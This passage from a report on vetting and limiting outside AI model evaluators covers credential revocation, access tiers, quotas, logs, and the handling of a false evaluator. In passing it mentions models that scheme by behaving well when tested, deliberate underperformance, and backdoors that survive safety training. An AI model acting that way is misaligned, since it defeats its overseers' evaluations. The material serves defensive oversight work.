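| Verifiable credential | Presenting a status, including its scope, to a developer | Yes, if it is tied to a key and the holder signs a challenge | The developer must decide which issuers to trust |
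| Public append-only log | Discovering false or altered entries | No | Somebody has to watch it |

None of the three would reveal a hidden owner, since a front can look after its keys as carefully as anyone else.

### Expiry and revocation

Larkfield's accreditation and its digital certificate expire on different dates, and the accreditor can withdraw the accreditation before either date. A saved copy of a register can therefore mislead a developer.

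Suppose a developer downloads the register every 30 days, and the accreditor withdraws Larkfield's accreditation on day 10.

| Day | Event | Status in the accreditor's register | Status in the developer's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer downloads the register | Accredited | Accredited |
| 10 | The accreditor withdraws the accreditation | Withdrawn | Accredited |
| 12 | Larkfield asks for access, and the developer consults its copy and agrees | Withdrawn | Accredited |
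| 30 | The developer downloads the register again | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The developer's copy of the register is wrong for 20 days, and Larkfield has access for 18 of them. Checking the live register on day 12 would have prevented this.

The delay grows if the developer copies a central database that is out of date. IAF (2023) requires accreditors to update CertSearch at least once a month. Suppose a register of AI evaluators followed the same rule, and the accreditor uploaded its data on days 5 and 35. The developer's download on day 30 would still show Larkfield as accredited. The withdrawal would reach the central database on day 35 and the developer on day 60, which is 50 days late. A test of 20 business days that began on day 12 would have finished nearly three weeks earlier. With two 30-day cycles, the longest possible delay is almost 60 days. CertSearch shows when the accreditor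 last updated or confirmed its data, so users can check how old the information is.

Alerts shorten the time it takes to learn that a supplier's certification has changed. UKAS's *Total confidence in accredited certifications at the touch of a button* (2024) describes free accounts that track these changes, and CertSearch has a similar service. However, an alert can't arrive until someone updates the database.

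The accreditor could instead issue credentials that last only a week. Suppose it issued Larkfield credentials on days 0 and 7, then withdrew the accreditation on day 10. It would refuse to issue another on day 14, so Larkfield would lose its proof of status four days after the withdrawal. Nobody would need to check a list of revoked credentials. However, an honest evaluator could lose its credential in the middle of a test if the accreditor's computers failed.

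Software that checks whether a certificate has been revoked needs a rule for what to do when the status service doesn't respond. Accepting the certificate would let an attacker use a revoked one by blocking the query, while refusing it would let a fault at the service interrupt legitimate work. D-Trust promises that its service will be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four and a half hours of failure a year. A developer deciding whether to release a model to an outsider can wait that long, so it can refuse the certificate until the service responds.

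DAkkS's documents are less clear about suspension. According to Kuch and Kirmes, DAkkS can demand immediate revocation of a seal if it suspends or withdraws an accreditation. The FAQ lists definitive withdrawal as a reason for revocation, but not suspension. Another answer in the FAQ, however, suggests that a full suspension would also end the symbol's validity. Revocation is permanent, so a laboratory would need a new seal once its suspension was lifted, which may make DAkkS reluctant to revoke a seal early. Until the rules are clearer, a developer should not take a valid seal as proof that the evaluator is not suspended.

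Revocation also doesn't invalidate the seals on earlier reports. A report that Larkfield sealed on day 5 will still verify after the withdrawal on day 10. That is fair if Larkfield lost its accreditation because its best testers had left that week. But if the accreditor discovered that Larkfield had invented results for a year, the reports containing those results will still carry valid seals. Readers therefore need to know the reason for a withdrawal as well as its date.

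A dishonest evaluator might also set its computer's clock back to day 5 and seal a new report. An independent time stamp would expose this, because another organisation records when it received the document. DAkkS makes time stamps optional for laboratories, so a developer or regulator that relies on sealed reports should insist on one.

### Which checks catch which deceptions

The table assumes that the developer reached the register independently and that the accreditor signs all its certificates with a key the developer trusts. "Sometimes" means the result depends on how current the information is or how carefully someone reads it.

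| Deception | Register entry | Accreditor's recognition | Call to the evaluator | Signature and chain | Fresh challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation that nobody granted | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real accreditation that does not cover the work | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Suspended or withdrawn accreditation | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Copied name, number or certificate | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
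| Invented accreditor with its own register | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Link to a counterfeit register | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Stolen private key | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Employee acting without permission | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Front organisation | No | No | No | No | No |

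## Limiting what an admitted evaluator can reach

A front organisation could pass every check described so far, and an impostor with a stolen key might pass most of them. A developer should therefore assume it will sometimes admit a false evaluator, and limit what any evaluator can see, copy and keep. These limits work even if nobody discovers the deception.

### Which controls depend on the evaluator

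Hurel and colleagues, who classified the risks of outside access for RUSI, also recommend controls against them. The table gives a shortened version.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs, secure enclaves, no export | Session logs, staff screening, rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
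| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on logging outputs for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited testing, coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting, coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities | Deadline in hours for reporting such abilities |
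| Accidental exposure | Tools that prevent data loss | Security training, a plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches, security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular access reviews, a closing checklist | End dates, identification of dormant accounts |

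Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for all the technical controls and for the procedures against capability reconstruction. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for the contract terms and the other procedures. In total, the developer is solely responsible for eight of the 21 boxes in the table and shares the other 13.

Shared duties are reasonable between honest parties, but a false evaluator will neglect its share. If Larkfield Labs were a front, it would sign a promise to destroy its transcripts and then keep them. The developer should ask how much of each shared control would still work if Larkfield did nothing. The developer can log sessions and close accounts without help, but it can't make Larkfield train its staff or admit to a breach. Contract terms would mostly help later, by giving the developer clear grounds to end the work and sue.

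The list has no row for model manipulation, even though Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. The nearest control is isolated fine-tuning, which they list under jailbreaks. A developer using the list should add a rule against using any copy an evaluator has altered in the released model.

### From approval to the first login

Suppose a developer approves Larkfield to test whether an unreleased model can break into a replica of a bank's network. Before the developer creates any accounts, the two sides should write down which version of the model Larkfield will test, which four employees will do the work, which tools they need and when they will finish. Hurel and colleagues advise evaluators to request only the access their test requires, and developers to make it technically difficult to extract more. The developer might therefore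 switch off the classifiers that block hacking requests but leave on the ones that block questions about biological weapons. Larkfield also doesn't need documents about how the developer trained the model.

Each of the four testers should have a separate account. With a shared login, the developer could not tell which tester had asked a suspicious question, and would have to shut out all four to remove one.

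Each tester should also log in with a hardware security key, a device that holds a private key and uses it to sign a fresh challenge at each login. The signature works only for the genuine site's address, so a fake login page can't reuse it. This protects the real Larkfield from phishing, but it doesn't help if the developer has already approved an impostor.

Hardware keys also don't protect a session after the user logs in. Software often keeps a session open with a token, a string of characters that lets it reconnect without another login. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen such tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot linked to companies' Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. Hurel and colleagues use the theft as their example of credential compromise. An AI developer can reduce this risk by making tokens expire within hours and accepting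 them only from the testers' registered computers.

### Why the model should stay on the developer's servers

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA shows that vetting recipients does not protect a model they can download. Citing a letter two US senators sent to Mark Zuckerberg that June, Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection. They do not say who posted the files.

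Better vetting would have reduced the risk, but it is a weak protection when many people hold a copy, because a single leak is enough to make the model public. Suppose a developer sends its weights to 100 researchers, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If better vetting cut each researcher's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance would still be nearly 10%. These percentages are invented, but the risk grows with every recipient.

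Hosted access, which Charnock and colleagues call "structured access", avoids this problem because the weights stay on the developer's servers and Larkfield uses the model through an interface.

Blocking exports protects some secrets better than others. Weights are far too large to copy by hand, but a prompt that defeats the safeguards may be only a paragraph long, and a tester could photograph or remember it. Results can also reveal more than the developer intended. According to Charnock and colleagues, log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Rounding them would make this harder, but would also make Larkfield's measurements of rare outcomes less precise.

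A secure enclave gives stronger protection. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the rest of the computer can't read, and it can prove which program it is running. Larkfield could send in a program that searches the model's activations for signs of deliberate underperformance, and the enclave would release only the agreed result. Larkfield would never see the weights, and the developer wouldn't need to see Larkfield's test. But the agreed result could leak secrets if it were too detailed, so somebody has to check the program before it runs.

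Enclaves are also not yet practical for all of this work. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. For example, existing enclave arrangements require all parties to be online at the same time. A developer that wants outside tests this year will probably have to use an ordinary hosted interface for most of them.

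### Logs, quotas and end dates

A log should record who connected, which files they opened and what they did. It is most useful when the developer can compare it with the evaluator's plan. Suppose Larkfield plans to run 40 hacking challenges, with 100 attempts at each and about 15 queries per attempt, for a total of about 60,000 queries. If the log shows 200,000, or a long series of questions about how the developer trained the model, the developer should call Larkfield and ask why.

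Monitoring can undermine honest evaluators' work, because the developer could learn their tests from the log and train its next model to pass them. To prevent this, the developer could let its security staff read the log but keep it from the people who train the model. Charnock and colleagues mention this kind of separation of duties among the safeguards that other industries use. Larkfield would still have to trust the developer to enforce the separation. If it didn't, a third party could hold the most sensitive parts of the log.

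An end date on an evaluator's access limits the loss even if the developer notices nothing. If Larkfield is a front that has passed every identity check, and its account allows 5,000 queries a day, the end date caps the total number of queries it can make.

| Account stays open for | Queries Larkfield could make |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 70,000 |
| 28 days | 140,000 |
| 180 days | 900,000 |

Closing the account after 14 days instead of 180 prevents 830,000 queries, or about 92% of the total. Anthropic attributed roughly 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek's distillation campaign. This account would reach that number on day 30, though the comparison is rough because outsiders don't know how much those exchanges helped DeepSeek.

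Expiry works well against copying, which takes many queries, but poorly against theft of a single dangerous answer. If Larkfield wanted working attack code for one bank, it might get the code on the first afternoon. Expiry is also useless if the developer renews accounts automatically, so each extension should require a new reason and a fresh look at the log.

When the engagement ends, the developer should close Larkfield's account, remove any tools it installed, cancel its tokens, delete the model copies it altered and close the folders it used. Hurel and colleagues warn that a backdoor in a tool connected to the model could preserve access after the account is closed, and that access to the underlying computing infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

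Shared folders are easy to forget. Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to outsiders. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. Hurel and colleagues list this as an example of access that stays open too long, although the problem was a misconfigured folder, not an old account. They know of no evidence that anyone misused the folder.

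### Stronger proof for deeper access

Hurel and colleagues suggest tiers of access based on an evaluator's clearance or the scope of its work, and a security assessment before access begins. They do not specify what proof each tier should require. One possible arrangement for Larkfield, using the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, would be:

| Access | Proof required first | Limits during the work |
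|---|---|---|
| Public model | The same as any customer | Normal safeguards |
| AL1, queries to an unreleased model | Confirmed identity, scope of accreditation and named staff | Daily quota and end date |
| AL2, log-probabilities and fine-tuning | Declared owners and funders, and a security assessment | Hosted access, no export, isolated copies |
| AL3, full internals and detailed documents | Staff screening in person, and evidence about funders from other sources | Developer's premises or a sealed environment, with a check on everything that leaves |

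Stricter proof requirements come with stricter limits because a patient front organization may eventually pass any test of identity or reputation. The danger also depends on the model's safeguards, not only on the depth of access. A version that never refuses can be more dangerous through a simple chat window than an ordinary version whose activations Larkfield can inspect. A developer that lowers the safeguards should therefore require at least the AL2 checks, even if Larkfield only sends prompts and reads answers.

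Charnock and colleagues base the level of access on the model rather than the evaluator. They think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model whose abilities have increased sharply. This would keep newcomers from the models that most need new testing methods. A developer could pair a newcomer with an established evaluator, or let the newcomer write tests for someone else to run.

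OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gives vetted cybersecurity researchers more permissive versions of its models for defensive work. OpenAI describes it as "an identity and trust-based framework". Hurel and colleagues note that the programme does not cover other kinds of evaluation. They do not describe what an applicant must prove or whether approved users are sorted into tiers, so their account is not enough to judge how well the programme would stop a front.

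Checking identity lets a developer ban a person instead of just an account, and it may deter people who fear prosecution. But it can't show what an approved researcher will do with the answers. Membership could also become a misleading credential. If OpenAI accepted Larkfield as a defender of computer networks, Larkfield might mention this to another developer as though OpenAI had assessed Larkfield's skill at evaluating models.

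### What the limits cost an honest evaluator

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators usually receive too little access. Evaluators who can study only a model's answers may miss a dangerous ability, and those with too little time or background information may also exaggerate one. An evaluator that can inspect activations can attack the model more effectively than one limited to queries.

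Quotas can cause the same problem. Suppose the model succeeds at one of Larkfield's hacking challenges only once in 1,000 attempts. If Larkfield tries 1,000 times, it has about a 37% chance of seeing no success. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 attempts, or 45,000 queries at 15 queries per attempt. All 40 challenges would take 1.8 million queries, twice what even the 180-day account allows. A quota that hinders theft could therefore lead an honest evaluator to publish a falsely reassuring report.

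Log-probabilities can sometimes ease this conflict because they let an evaluator detect rare answers with fewer queries. A developer that withholds them for security reasons may have to either allow far more queries or accept a less reliable test.

Short deadlines cause a similar problem. A 14-day account contains only ten business days, half the minimum for AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is especially hard on Apollo, because a scheming model may behave well whenever it suspects a test, and a few days' worth of answers might not distinguish it from a safe one. Apollo would benefit from seeing the model's reasoning and having time to design a second test if the first produced an odd result. The four months its staff are due to spend inside OpenAI should help.

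Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to older versions of a model, so that others can repeat a test and developers can't select only the best results. The developer could allow this and still let accounts expire automatically. It could keep a frozen copy of the model on its own servers and open a new account, with its own end date, whenever someone has a good reason to repeat the work.

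Charnock and colleagues think the security risks of deeper access can probably be managed, and they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. They add that companies often arrange outside assessments voluntarily, so the benefits of more access might outweigh its drawbacks. That inference is weak because those assessments mostly involved limited access, so they are little evidence of whether companies would gain from opening up their models' internals.

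Secure remote access could meet both needs for much model testing. Larkfield could run its hacking challenges, read log-probabilities and examine activations on the developer's servers without taking the model away. Larkfield would need a large enough quota, and the developer would need staff to answer questions and repair the system when it failed. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate the work but acknowledge that some companies may lack people with the right experience.

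This approach would work less well when Larkfield brings its own software. Someone has to check that the software can't be used to smuggle out secrets, and someone has to approve the results that leave. If the developer does both, it could block an embarrassing finding by calling it a security problem. An outside reviewer could settle such disputes, although the developer would have to trust that reviewer too.

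Remote access is also a poor way to investigate a company. An evaluator that wants to know whether managers ignored a warning needs to read documents and question people. Developers can use supervised reading rooms, escorts and staff screening for this, as other industries do. Daily contact in person makes it harder for an impostor to keep up a false identity, but staff may reveal things in conversation that a remote interface would not have released.

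### Contact outside the official channels

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026 shows how quickly contact with an evaluator can become disputed. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, an OpenAI spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was.

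The researchers dispute this. Korbak was the main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

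Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. The researchers said in their joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

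Wang's case concerned an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

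Readers cannot tell from the published accounts who is right. OpenAI has not released its evidence, and its accusations are too vague for the researchers to disprove easily. Nobody in the dispute has suggested that METR was a false evaluator. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

The dispute still matters for access controls, because a conversation can bypass all of them. If Larkfield were a front, one of its testers could befriend an engineer and ask which safeguards were proving difficult to build. The engineer might think this was a normal part of helping an evaluator. Account activity would look normal, and the tester could keep asking questions even after Larkfield's account was closed.

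Evaluators need staff to explain strange results and admit what the official documents leave out, so a developer should not forbid informal contact. It could instead give employees a written list of what they may share with each evaluator, a recorded channel for sharing it, and someone who can decide doubtful cases the same day. Staff should also be able to report suspected misconduct to a regulator without using that channel. If the developer accuses someone of breaking the rules, it should put the accusation in writing so that the person can answer it.

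If Wang's account is right, OpenAI also had a simpler problem with old permissions. Developers should apply the same end dates to employees' extra access as to evaluators' accounts. Otherwise an impostor who took over one employee's login might be able to open inboxes and files that the employee hadn't needed for months.

### After discovering a false evaluator

If the developer learns on day 4 that a rival may secretly own Larkfield, it should suspend every Larkfield account immediately and ask for an explanation afterwards. Waiting until day 9 would allow another 25,000 queries, at 5,000 a day. A suspension harms an honest evaluator less than a cancelled contract does, provided someone reviews it quickly and extends the evaluator's deadline if the suspicion proves wrong.

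The developer must also save the logs and a sealed copy of anything investigators may need before it deletes Larkfield's working folders and altered models. It should then find out what Larkfield saw and assume that all of it has leaked, which may mean changing passwords, rebuilding a classifier or delaying a release. If Larkfield had permission to alter a copy of the model, nobody should try to clean and reuse that copy. Hurel and colleagues cite research on backdoors that survived safety training.

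If an impostor used Larkfield's name, the developer should tell the real Larkfield immediately. Larkfield may then tell other developers which requests were genuine. The accreditation body also needs to know, so that it can warn people who look up Larkfield's entry or, if Larkfield itself is a front, consider suspending its accreditation.

Other developers probably need the warning most urgently, because a false evaluator that has lost access to one model may apply for another the same week. A useful warning would include the names, email addresses, internet addresses and documents the evaluator used, and how sure the developer is that the evaluator is false. Hurel and colleagues propose that the industry share signs of threats to evaluator access. They mention as a model the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate their responses to terrorist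 content.

A shared warning system could also damage honest evaluators. A developer that disliked Larkfield's findings might tell competing developers that Larkfield is suspicious. The system should therefore label unproven suspicions clearly, let the evaluator see and answer the accusation, and require a correction if the accusation turns out to be false. In an urgent case, the developer can send the warning first and hear the evaluator's reply within a few days.

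The developer then has to re-examine Larkfield's earlier reports, starting with any that influenced a decision to release a model people still use. Rerunning the published tests would not reveal what Larkfield left out, so the developer also needs the old logs, which should still contain any prompt that Larkfield omitted. The developer can then fix the flaw that the prompt exposed. This is a good reason to keep the logs long after the account has closed.

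An independent evaluator should do at least part of this review. The developer has an interest in finding that its released models are still safe, and a stronger one if it secretly owned Larkfield. Regulators and customers who relied on the reports should learn during the review which conclusions are in doubt. Some of Larkfield's tests may have been sound, and their results can stand once someone else has repeated the tests.
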